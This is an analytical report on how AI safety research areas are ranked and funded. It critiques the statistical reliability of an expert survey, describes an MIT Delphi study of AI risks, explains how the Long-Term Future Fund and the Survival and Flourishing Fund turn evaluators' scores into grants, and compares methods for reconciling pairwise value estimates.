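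O'Brien and colleagues also identify areas that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. They count eight in their summary, but their table lists nine. Six concern security, such as controlling who can access a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and checking the hardware and software supply chain. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, multi-year programmes for these areas.

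One of the nine, understanding how language models reason, is also among the 15 areas they call most promising. They say that list required an average of at least 4 on both questions, but this area scored 3.5 for tractability. The area ranked 11th is also on the list despite missing the cut-off, while the areas ranked 16th and 19th meet it but aren't on the list.

### How far chance could move a score

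With so few raters, the areas in third and fifth place could easily have come out in the opposite order, so a funder can't safely conclude from the ranking that the third is better than the fifth.

Take the evaluation of deception, which came third with four raters on each question. Suppose that marks on each scale have a standard deviation of 0.8 and that the four raters are a random draw from a larger pool of experts. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average, is then 0.8 ÷ √4 = 0.4 for each question. For the product of the two averages, treating their errors as independent, it is about:

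√((4.25 × 0.4)² + (4.75 × 0.4)²) ≈ 2.5

Cyber evaluations, in fifth place, are only 1.06 points behind.

The 0.8 is an assumption, because O'Brien and colleagues give variances for only 15 areas and this isn't one of them. However, the averages limit the possible marks. Four marks that average 4.75 must be three 5s and a 4. Four that average 4.25 could be 5, 4, 4, 4; 5, 5, 4, 3; or 5, 5, 5, 2. The standard error of the score is about 1.6, 2.5 or 3.7 respectively, and all three are larger than the gap.

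The two areas have the same average for tractability, and their importance ratings add up to 19 and 18. They would have tied if one person had chosen "strongly agree" instead of "agree" for the importance of cyber evaluations.

Capability forecasting's first place is just as fragile. All three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its score would have fallen to 19.13, tying it with cyber evaluations.

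Averages from small groups vary more, so they tend to land near the top or bottom of a ranking. Nine of the 76 areas had only three answers to at least one of the two questions, and all nine finished in the top 12 or the bottom nine. They include all four areas of deep learning theory, which the same three people probably rated. The evidence that specialists think little of deep learning theory is therefore much weaker than the evidence on alignment theory, where each area had at least ten raters.

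Detecting hidden capabilities ranked sixth. Sixteen people rated it and mostly agreed, so its standard error is only about 0.8. A funder who wanted to follow the panel would have better evidence for this area than for the one in first place.

Large differences are more reliable. Between two areas with four raters each, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.8, a gap must be about 6.5 points to be twice its standard error, which is roughly the gap between 3rd and 42nd place. The ranking is good evidence that these specialists prefer dangerous-capability evaluations to research on loss landscapes, but weak evidence about the order of the top 30. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many.

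### Why more raters do not remove a shared error

A larger panel, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend, reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that raters share.

Suppose each of n raters makes errors with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. If r is zero, the variance of their average is s²/n, which shrinks towards nothing as the panel grows. If r is above zero, every pair of raters adds some shared error, and the variance of the average becomes:

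s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

More raters shrink the second term but leave the first alone. Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth. With r = 0.3:

| Raters | Worth this many independent raters |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 2.9 |
| 53 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 |

If r is 0.3, a panel of any size is worth at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, independent raters. Nobody knows the true value of r for alignment researchers, because measuring it would require comparing their ratings with the right answers, which aren't available.

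The correlation between raters' errors is probably above zero, since people who work on the same area read the same papers. If they all assume that a dangerous capability will show up when someone tests for it, they will all overrate evaluations by a similar amount.

Shared errors also make a panel look more certain than it is, because they don't appear as disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues treat low variance as a sign of strong consensus, and the five areas with the lowest variance they report are all in their top 15. The standard error of 0.8 for detecting hidden capabilities assumes that its 16 raters made independent errors. If those errors had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 2.3, after including the shared error that doesn't show up in the spread of ratings.

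Shared errors damage a ranking when they favour particular areas. If everyone overestimates what $10 million can buy by the same amount in every area, the scores are too high but the order barely changes.

### What the promise score favours

Multiplying the two averages favours areas that score fairly well on both. Access control averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, while uncertainty quantification, which estimates how confident a model should be, averaged 3.75 for both. Each pair adds up to 7.5, but uncertainty quantification has the higher product and ranks 35th, while access control ranks 44th. This is reasonable if an area needs both qualities to deserve funding, as O'Brien and colleagues believe.

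A bigger problem is that the ratings measure how strongly experts agree that an area would significantly reduce the risk, not how large the reduction would be. If one rater is sure that an area would reduce the risk by a tenth, and another that a different area would remove it almost entirely, both could "strongly agree". The two areas would then get the same score, although one would reduce the risk many times more. The threshold for severe harm makes this worse. Because 100 deaths is enough to count, research that would prevent a few industrial accidents could score as highly as research that would prevent human extinction.

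The two statements also differ in that importance is about solving an area's core challenges, whereas tractability is about making measurable advances on them. An area could be rated highly on both even if $10 million would produce visible progress without bringing a solution much closer. Evaluation research may benefit especially, because its results are measurements. Wentworth's complaint that funders reward visible progress also applies to the wording of the tractability statement.

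The fixed budget puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. It clearly lowered the ranking of security work, since access control was joint third on importance. It explains much less of theory's low ranking. On importance alone, verifiable architectures would have come 41st instead of 45th, and embedded agency 58th instead of 59th. Respondents thought that theory would take longer than two years, but on average they also thought that solving its problems would reduce severe harm less than solving those in other areas.

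No question covered neglectedness, meaning how little money and effort an area already gets. The tractability statement refers to "additional" investment, so careful raters might have allowed for existing funding, but nobody can tell how many did. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless call dangerous-capability evaluations undercapitalised. From the survey, they cite five of the 31 respondents who favoured this kind of work, who wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck. They also report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had already given $25 million for testing AI agents on realistic tasks, two and a half times the sum in their question.

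### Specialists marking their own fields

Because of the survey's design, most areas were rated by people who work on them. Specialists know best what another $10 million could achieve, but they also have careers and grants at stake. If an area averaged 3.5 on both questions and each rater added half a point to both answers, its score would rise from 12.25 to 16, moving it from about 50th place to 19th. The responses were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether specialists had inflated the ratings of their own areas.

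*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* raises a similar concern that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be overrepresented in surveys on when AGI will arrive. But the IAPS results don't suggest that everyone was promoting their own work. The specialists who rated applications of control theory to AI safety gave the area only 2.6 for tractability, and the deep learning theorists ranked their own subject last.

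Even honest specialists may use the scale differently. Hardly anyone compared all the fields, so the ranking compares ratings from different small groups. All the areas on interactions between agents were rated highly, but each had at most seven raters, who were probably mostly the same people. Those raters may have spotted a neglected danger or may just rate generously.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders. But respondents rated about ten areas each on average, mostly in fields they had chosen to work in, so it would be surprising if many had found nothing worth funding.

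### The MIT study and rounds of feedback

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these problems in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland that covered AI risks rather than research areas. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years, including AI systems pursuing their own goals, cyberattacks, and job losses. Experts again rated only risks they knew about, but each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

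The team used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's answers and reasons. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October they saw charts of the group's ratings and the anonymized explanations, and could change their own ratings. The team repeated this in November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

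This procedure limits information cascades because everyone answers once before hearing from the others, and comments are anonymous, so nobody can defer to a famous professor. It can also clear up misunderstandings. For example, two people who disagree about the importance of feature and circuit analysis might find that one was imagining a complete explanation of a model and the other a slightly better diagnostic tool.

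The feedback can also create agreement without adding knowledge. Suppose the seven raters of feature and circuit analysis saw how divided they were and all moved to 4. The variance would fall to zero, but if the low raters had only deferred to the majority, the panel would have lost information. Feedback can reduce individual mistakes while raising r in the formula. Comparing the first and last rounds would at least show how far raters moved, but the main text of the MIT study doesn't report that comparison.

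The experts rated severity by dividing 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was, rather than by marking their agreement with a statement. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, the figure IAPS used for severe harm, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions.

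Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The top-ranked risks are nearly tied on average severity, with three at 3.49 out of 5 and the fifth at 3.44.

They dealt with the problem of separate panels by also asking every expert to choose their top three concerns from the full list of risks. No risk got more than 27% of the experts' votes. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures, but overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a top concern and 20th when specialists rated severity. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask a similar question, so we don't know how their ranking would have looked if all 53 respondents had chosen from the full list.

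Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts who volunteered for the MIT survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The study also doesn't show which research a funder should support. The experts thought catastrophe was less likely if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. Their estimate for AI systems that pursue their own goals fell by eight percentage points to 9%. The drop might mean they think the problem is tractable, or only that a high estimate has more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish between these explanations. They suggest another Delphi study to rate possible precautions on effectiveness and tractability.

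## How two AI safety funds turn scores into grants

A funder with a ranking of research areas still has to decide which individual projects to fund. Two funds that support AI safety research have published how they make such decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) averages its managers' scores and compares the result with a threshold. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives each of its evaluators a share of the money to direct. The same opinions can lead to different grants under the two rules, especially when only two people are enthusiastic about a project.

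### How the Long-Term Future Fund votes

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, mostly to early-stage projects. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, with an average grant of about $34,600. By August 2023, it was short of money. Open Philanthropy, which had historically supplied about 40% of its funding, had switched to matching other people's donations. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published that month, explained to donors how the fund chose grants and what it would fund with more money.

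The Long-Term Future Fund assigns each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then score it. If the average score is above a threshold, the fund approves the grant. This is more mechanical than the method it used in April 2019, which mixed independent voting with discussion aimed at consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

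The managers score at different times, so the first can influence the rest. The ARM Fund, a related fund concerned with AI risk, uses the same procedure. Its page *Our grantmaking process* explains that the other managers read the principal investigator's written assessment before they vote. Seeing the reasons makes a cascade less likely, but the scores still aren't independent.

The threshold depends on how much money the fund has. To show donors what this meant, Caleb Parikh, one of the post's authors, ranked six months of applications by average score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. His co-author Linch Zhang then altered and blended real applications into fictional ones:

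| Budget for six months | Threshold | A fictional grant that needs at least this budget |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | far above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new failure modes in advanced models |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability |
| $5 million | 2.5, used from November 2022 to July 2023 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher |
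| $7.5 million | 2.0, used before November 2022 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations, after an earlier grant led to no substantial results |
| $10 million | lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present an alignment paper that the managers don't think matters much |

In August 2023 the threshold was 2.9, between the levels for $1 million and $5 million. A project that averaged 2.7 would have received a grant in June but been rejected in August with the same scores. The fund was also receiving more and better applications, so funding everything above 2.0 would now have taken $7.5 million, more than it had ever spent in six months when 2.0 was the threshold.

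Zhang also described a typical borderline case. A recent graduate of a leading university asks for six to twelve months' pay to explore a project. A fairly prominent safety researcher is mentoring the applicant and likes the idea, but the fund's managers don't. The applicant has been to some reading groups and seems able, though not exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score a bit below 2.5 and just above 2.0. A stronger track record would raise his opinion, and rumours of dishonesty would lower it.

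The scores are less informative than an eleven-point scale suggests. Managers mostly judge how likely a grant is to belong above the threshold, and they don't take much care over obvious cases. A manager who gives one project +5 and another +3 may be surer that the first belongs above the threshold without expecting it to do more good. Old scores are therefore a poor way to identify the fund's best grants.

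LTFF doesn't appear to have published a newer account of its voting, so its threshold in 2025 and 2026 is unclear. According to an undated page from the ARM Fund, that fund's threshold is "likely" between 2.5 and 3, and other reviewers carry out due diligence after the vote.

### The S-process, step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for philanthropists, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It calls its method the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation" (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Each evaluator, called a recommender, states a marginal value function for every applicant instead of voting on applications. This function is a curve that shows how much good each further dollar would do. A computer then uses the curves to work out how each recommender would spend a given budget.

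The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has served as a recommender several times. Zvi (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, describes these steps:

1. A separate group of people, the speculation granters, read the applications and can give money straight away. An application that gets at least $10,000 from them goes on to the main round.
2. The recommenders read the applications, investigate some of them, and draw their curves.
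3. They discuss the applications in three or four meetings of three hours each, and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn and any other funders decide how much money each recommender will direct.
5. The recommenders take simulated turns. At each turn, $1,000 of a recommender's budget goes to the applicant for whom that person's curve is highest, given what everyone has allocated so far. This continues until the budgets run out.
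6. SFF deducts any speculation grant that an applicant has already received.

The funder strongly influences the outcome. Tallinn draws curves too, but his show how much he values each additional dollar that a given recommender directs, and in 2025 he could also adjust the final grants. SFF had six recommenders in its Main Track that year, three in a Freedom Track and three in a Fairness Track. An applicant's chances depended heavily on which recommenders it had impressed. SFF expected the two smaller tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the Freedom recommenders ended up with $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million per person, and the Fairness recommenders with $1.8 million, or about $0.6 million per person.

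*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this arrangement with a typical foundation, where the donor gives money and broad directions but mostly leaves the details to the foundation. Under the S-process, the recommenders have to convince the donor again in every round.

The shape of the curves also affects the grants. In earlier rounds a recommender could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money became useless, and the bend of the line between them. If the line is straight and a charity asks for $100,000, its 50,000th dollar is worth half as much as its first. If the same charity asks for $500,000 and the recommender believes it could use that much, the 50,000th dollar is worth 90% as much as the first, so even the first $100,000 is easier to get. By 2024 recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces, which let them value the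 first $100,000 highly and anything beyond it at almost nothing.

### A small round worked through

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only recommenders, and an interpretability lab, a theory group and a training course have applied. To keep the example short, each turn moves $100,000 instead of $1,000. The table shows how much each recommender values an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| | Lab | Theory group | Course |
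|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 5, 1 |
| Ben | 6, 3, 1 | 9, 7, 2 | 4, 3, 0 |

The funder gives Ana $300,000 and Ben $200,000, and Ana goes first:

1. Ana funds the lab, which she values at 10.
2. Ben funds the theory group, at 9.
3. The lab's second $100,000 is worth 6 to Ana, so she funds the course, at 7.
4. Ben returns to the theory group, at 7.
5. Ana returns to the lab, at 6.

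The lab and the theory group get $200,000 each, and the course gets $100,000. Ana thinks the theory group is worthless, but she has no way to stop Ben from funding it. The simulation would give the same result if she thought the group was harmful.

If the funder averages the curves instead, the lab's three amounts are worth 8, 4.5 and 1.5, the theory group's 4.5, 3.5 and 1, and the course's 5.5, 4 and 0.5. The best way to spend $500,000 is then to give the lab and the course $200,000 each and the theory group $100,000. The funder would have reached the same result by keeping the original rule and moving $100,000 from Ben's budget to Ana's.

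The rule gives recommenders some reason to misstate their views. Suppose Ben goes first and really values the lab's first $100,000 at 10. If he reports this, he pays for it himself and has only $100,000 left for the theory group. If he writes 6, he can spend his whole budget on theory while Ana pays for the lab. But he gains nothing by undervaluing the course, whereas under averaging he could use low scores to keep a rival project from being funded. Larks, a forum writer who had been involved in the process, thought it gave evaluators less incentive to be dishonest than other systems.

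Zvi openly made a similar calculation. In 2024 he put much less weight on training programmes and other ways of bringing people into the field, partly because he expected other recommenders to rank them highly. He also gave a low value to large contributions to METR, which evaluates frontier models, because he thought everyone knew it did great work and it could raise money elsewhere. His curves therefore reflected his guesses about other funders as well as his opinion of the work, so anyone who read them as ratings of promise would underestimate his opinion of METR.

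### What it is like to be a recommender

Zvi had well over 100 charities to evaluate in 2024, and about $1 million depended on his decisions. He compares the experience to blitz chess. He read most applications once, glanced at some of the supporting documents, and moved on if the charity seemed unlikely to meet his bar. Even the organisations he studied most closely generally got 30 to 60 minutes on the phone and little more.

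He also saw applicants adapt to the process. After the 2021 round, he wrote publicly that it rewarded applicants for asking for large sums and telling a clear story that linked them to credible people. In 2024 many applicants did both, so he went through the list again to mark down aggressive requests and reward modest ones.

In 2021, Zvi struggled to find enough worthy applicants. By his third round, there were more high-quality applications than the round could support, he reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025). The curves are useful here because they continue past the point where the money runs out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists further grants for other donors to consider.

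The harshest account is *SFF is very suboptimal*, by a recommender in the 2026 round. SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. The author thinks he read no application in full, and says recommenders often relied on AI-written summaries. He also believes several people drew curves that didn't match their views. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million, but that person raised the limit for some applicants after the author objected.

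Another recommender from the round endorsed the essay but thought the $1.7 million limit made more sense in context. A representative of the company that runs the process corrected several details. Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but had to form opinions on only 50, and they could divide the deeper investigations among themselves.

The misdrawn curves are a more serious problem than the faulty software. A recommender who draws 50 curves can't easily foresee the resulting grants, which depend on everyone else's curves and on budgets the funder sets at the end, whereas a manager who scores a project +3 can see roughly what that vote will do. The essay's author still thinks SFF does considerable good, and guesses that its grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

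The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has kept the method for 2026. It expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million and to announce its recommendations in the autumn. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* adds separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. *Lightcone Commons* announces a competing funding platform, built on the software that SFF and an earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, used to distribute more than $100 million. Donors can join or leave the platform at any time and can defer to evaluators they trust.

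### Two enthusiasts against five mild supporters

The difference between the two funds' rules is easiest to see with an unusual project. Suppose five managers score two proposals:

| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 |
| Project B | 5, 5, −2, −1, −1 | 1.2 |

A fund that averages its managers' scores ranks A above B. If each manager instead has a separate budget, B's two supporters can fund it, and A may get nothing because each of the five managers prefers some other project. At LTFF's threshold of 2.9, neither project would get a grant.

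Some controversial projects can still be funded under averaging. Five scores must total more than 14.5 to average above 2.9, so two managers who give +5 can get a proposal past that mark if the other three give it 1, 2 and 2. LTFF's other managers may score an application but don't have to, so some decisions could rest on two or three votes. With two votes, a principal investigator's +5 and a colleague's +1 average 3. LTFF also says it tries to be very willing to fund "weird things" that its managers personally believe in. But because the scale stops at 5, B's two supporters can't outvote three colleagues who think it slightly harmful, however good they believe it is.

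The case for letting them go ahead is that a few research projects may produce most of the value, and these may look bad to most judges beforehand. Suppose each of six recommenders independently has a 10% chance of recognising an excellent project. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If the project needed at least four to recognise it, its chance of going ahead would be about 0.1%.

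The same calculation also gives a reason not to let each recommender fund projects alone. If a project is harmful and each recommender has a 10% chance of mistaking it for an excellent one, there is again a 47% chance that somebody funds it. With twelve recommenders, the chance rises to 72%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can each act alone, the more likely it is that the most mistaken of them will. Recommenders who share sources would make fewer separate mistakes, but they would also miss the same excellent projects.

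So the choice between the rules depends on what applications funders expect. If the worst a project can do is waste $50,000, a fund can accept many mistakes for one great success. But the objections of three colleagues should count for a lot when a project might speed up dangerous AI or publish a recipe for a pathogen. A fund could use budgets for ordinary projects and require wider agreement wherever someone sees a serious risk of harm. Experiments on how reviewers treat novel proposals are relevant to the case for accepting mistakes, but they come from other fields.

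The SFF announcement shows how far a real round can depend on enthusiasts. It warns that the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. The round also included an artificial participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which directed $3.58 million using the average of everyone's curves. Four organisations show the range:

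| | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| PIBBSS, which runs an alignment fellowship | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| FAR AI, a safety research group | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

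FAR AI resembles project A. Nearly three quarters of its money came from the average, which suggests that many recommenders liked it and few put it first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute looks more like project B, since a single three-person track supplied 97% of its recommendation.

A zero in the synthetic column, which 57 of the 88 listed recommendations have, doesn't prove that the average recommender disliked an organisation, though. The artificial recommender takes turns with the real ones, so if enthusiasts have already given an organisation $1.5 million, the next dollar may have little value on the average curve. To find out what averaging alone would have done, SFF would have to rerun the simulation with the whole budget under the average curves.

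At least two grants also went through because some recommenders strongly favored them, despite public objections from others. SFF marks a grant with one asterisk when a recommender wants to publicly disown it, and with two when more than one does. Zig Zag Technology got one asterisk and $30,000. Ovelle Bio got two asterisks and $667,000, including $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, so even averaging didn't keep out a project that at least two recommenders wanted to disown. The announcement doesn't include their reasons. They may have thought the company was harmful, or just a poor use of money.

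Objectors had slightly more power in the 2021 round, when a single objection could keep a grant off the public list, although the applicant still got the money. The recommenders unanimously agreed to give up this power because anyone who could object to a grant and didn't would seem to approve of it.

There is less evidence that the rule helps fund the neglected successes that are meant to justify it. In 2024, Zvi still thought that getting people to take enough risks was a "huge problem", and that it was hard to back abstract mathematics on the chance that it might change the world. Some of this work did get money in 2025, when SFF recommended $258,000 for Wentworth's research and $244,000 for two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network, although the specialists in the IAPS survey had ranked alignment theory low. But the Synthetic Mean Recommender contributed to all three, so Tallinn's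 choice of recommenders may explain these grants as much as the rule for combining their views does.

### Friends, references and written reasons

Formal scores can still depend on informal reputation. Zvi was most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as a big accomplishment he could verify, or someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it. He asked himself whether this created a problem of insiders against outsiders and answered, "Oh, hell yes". He tried to correct for it but doubted he had done enough.

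The Long-Term Future Fund's older write-ups show this reliance in detail. *August 2019* (2019) explains 13 grants worth $415,697, and the manager most excited about each grant usually wrote its explanation. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, recommended $36,982 for a doctoral student in AI strategy at Oxford. He wrote that he was not very excited about the work of the group led by the student's co-supervisor, but he supported the grant because he trusted the judgment of Nick Bostrom and other researchers at the institute where the group was based. In December 2021 the fund gave $305,000 to the first PIBBSS fellowship, primarily because strong mentors were excited about it.

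Relying on mentors is reasonable when a programme has no results yet. But if the next funder takes LTFF's grant as a recommendation, the same few mentors' opinions are counted twice. PIBBSS later did very well in SFF's Freedom Track, but the published amounts don't show whether SFF's recommenders were impressed by the fellowship's record or by its reputation.

Conflicts of interest are common too. Alex Zhu, another LTFF manager, wrote up four of the August 2019 grants and declared a possible conflict for three. One recipient was living with him and doing odd jobs for him. Another was a friend and former housemate, and the third had been a friend since university. The fund added comments from Habryka as a check on the first of these grants, but Habryka also knew the applicant and had a good impression of him.

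Three declarations out of four are partly a sign of honesty, even if they look bad, because a grant agreed informally between friends would have left no record. In a field this small, a fund that excluded everyone who knew an applicant would often exclude the people best able to judge the work. How much a friendship can influence a grant depends on how the fund combines opinions. Under averaging, a manager who overrates a friend by 3 points raises the average of five scores by 0.6, enough to lift a project from 2.4 to 3.0. Under the S-process, a biased recommender with a large budget can fund a friend without anyone else's support, so SFF needs stricter rules about conflicts. In 2021, recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about an organisation but couldn't fund it.

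Even with such rules, colleagues still judge each other's employers. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their track supplied only $46,000 of the institute's $1.6 million, so there is no sign in the figures that they favoured it. But their selection shows how few senior people the funds have to choose from.

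The main advantage of writing down the reasons for a grant is that others can argue with them. Habryka said he had tried to give the reasons that actually drove his decisions, even where other arguments would have been easier to defend. A reader who distrusts Bostrom's institute can therefore discount the Oxford grant, which would be impossible if the fund had only praised the student's plan. But supporters write these explanations, so readers would seldom see the argument of a manager who scored a grant −2, even though it might have been the better one. SFF's tables show disagreement more clearly, through the amounts from each track and the asterisks. They don't include reasons, though recommenders may publish their own evaluations.

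### Comparing scores with results

Neither fund appears to have published a comparison of its scores with what the projects later achieved, so it's unclear whether projects that scored 4 do better than projects that scored 3. Habryka estimated that the August 2019 grants were about 25% less cost-effective than those of the previous round, but he was comparing his expectations for both, only months after the earlier grants. Past results do affect decisions about individual applicants. One of LTFF's fictional applicants falls to the 2.0 level after an earlier grant produced little.

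SFF does evaluate its speculation granters. If the recommenders in the main round rate a speculation grant highly, the granter gets the money back to give away again, sometimes with more added. This rewards granters for agreeing with a later panel that had more time and information. It may well improve their choices, but granters could also get more money to give away by learning the panel's tastes, including its mistakes. The recommenders also change from round to round, and *SFF is very suboptimal* criticizes SFF for having nobody responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next.

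LTFF could use data it already has to run a fairly good test of whether grants near its funding threshold make a difference. It approved projects with average scores between 2.5 and 2.9 until July 2023 and rejected projects with the same scores afterwards. Someone could compare what the two groups of applicants had done a few years later. If the rejected applicants did about as well without the money, the earlier grants probably achieved little. The comparison would be imperfect because some rejected applicants will have found another funder, and they may have been the strongest of the group.

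## Six researchers compare nine AI safety grants

A fund can check its judgment by reviewing what its past grants achieved. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) tried a version of this with another funder's grants. He asked six researchers how valuable nine grants had turned out to be relative to each other. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made the nine grants in 2018, for a total of about $4.1 million.

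The researchers estimated the grants' relative values, meaning how many times more valuable one was than another. Someone can believe one grant did five times as much good as another without knowing how much good either did. Unlike SFF's marginal value functions, these estimates compared whole grants after the money had been spent.

Sempere asked participants to estimate the value of each grant in hindsight, counting only the difference the grant itself had made. If another funder would have paid for the same work, a grant could be worth almost nothing even if the project was excellent. Participants ignored cost, since anyone could divide the value by it later.

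The participants were Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen, Jaime Sevilla, Daniel Filan and an anonymous researcher. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted and who already knew something about AI safety and Open Philanthropy's grants. Most spent two to three hours on the exercise.

### Comparing grants in pairs and in a tree

For the first procedure, participants used a web app that Sempere had introduced in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (2021). The app showed them two grants at a time, and they entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces such ratio questions to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 and notes that they are harder to answer than questions about which of two things is better.

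Participants could answer with a range, such as "1 to 10" if they were 90% sure the ratio lay between those numbers. The app treated the range as a lognormal distribution, a bell curve over the logarithm of the ratio, so the midpoint was √(1 × 10), or about 3.2. The app chose the pairs with merge sort, a standard sorting method, which prevented circular rankings (A above B, B above C, C above A) and reduced the number of comparisons from a possible 36 to, in Sevilla's case, 20.

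For the second procedure, Sempere sorted the grants into five groups, including AI governance and abstract alignment research. Participants compared each grant with a reference grant in its group, and each reference grant with one year of Paul Christiano's work. Suppose someone valued a set of policy seminars at a fifth of a university grant, the university grant at a tenth of a year of Christiano's work, and a third grant at half a year. The seminars would be worth 0.02 of a year, and the third grant would be worth 25 times as much as the seminars.

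A tree has only one route between any two grants, so its answers can't contradict each other. *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (2025) proposes a general-purpose method that also prevents contradictions. It reduces the quantities needed to describe someone's preferences among nine options from 36 to nine. This saves effort, but it also removes a way to check whether people's judgments are reliable.

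### When three comparisons don't fit together

Suppose a participant says that project A is worth 3 times as much as B, and B is worth 10 times as much as C. Together, these answers imply that A is worth 30 times as much as C, but when she compares A and C directly, she says 8 times.

All three answers fit the same order, with A first and C last, but they disagree about the size of the gaps. Since 30 is 3.75 times 8, at least one answer must be wrong by a factor of about 1.55 (the cube root of 3.75) or more. It's impossible to tell which one from the numbers alone.

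In an earlier trial of the app, reported in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere reconciled such answers by giving one reference item a value of 1. He then valued each other item at the geometric mean of the values implied by every chain of comparisons from it to the reference that moved only up or only down in value. With C as the reference, A has two such chains, which give 30 and 8, so its value is √(30 × 8), or about 15.5. B has only its direct comparison, so its value stays at 10.

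The answer depends on the choice of reference. If B is the reference, the chain from A through C goes down and then up, so the rule excludes it. The direct comparison between A and C then has no effect, and A is worth 30 times C.

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, proposes a regression that avoids this problem. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences. The regression finds the values whose differences come closest to the stated ones, as measured by the sum of squared errors. In this example it changes each answer by the same factor, about 1.55:

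| | Participant's answer | Sempere's rule, C as reference | Sempere's rule, B as reference | Moss's regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compared with B | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.9 |
| B compared with C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.4 |
| A compared with C | 8 | 15.5 | 30 | 12.4 |

The regression is the better default, but it assumes that the errors are random. Asking the participant why she said 8 would be more useful. She may have remembered something good about C when she saw it next to A, in which case 8 could be her best answer. Or she may have been reluctant to enter a large number. Moss advises raters not to aim for consistency while they answer, because an answer worked out from earlier ones adds no information. They can still review the contradictions afterwards.

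Real contradictions were often much larger. In the earlier trial, six researchers compared 15 documents, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Four of the researchers later took part in the grants experiment. One chain of Yagudin's answers implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but he said 33 times when he compared them directly. For another pair, a chain of Leech's answers implied a ratio of 50,000, but his direct answer was 10.

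Moss used the trial's data to measure how far each rater's answers were from the fitted values. For five of the six, the typical discrepancy was a factor of roughly 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's was about 9, but it fell to 2.4 once Moss removed four outlying answers.

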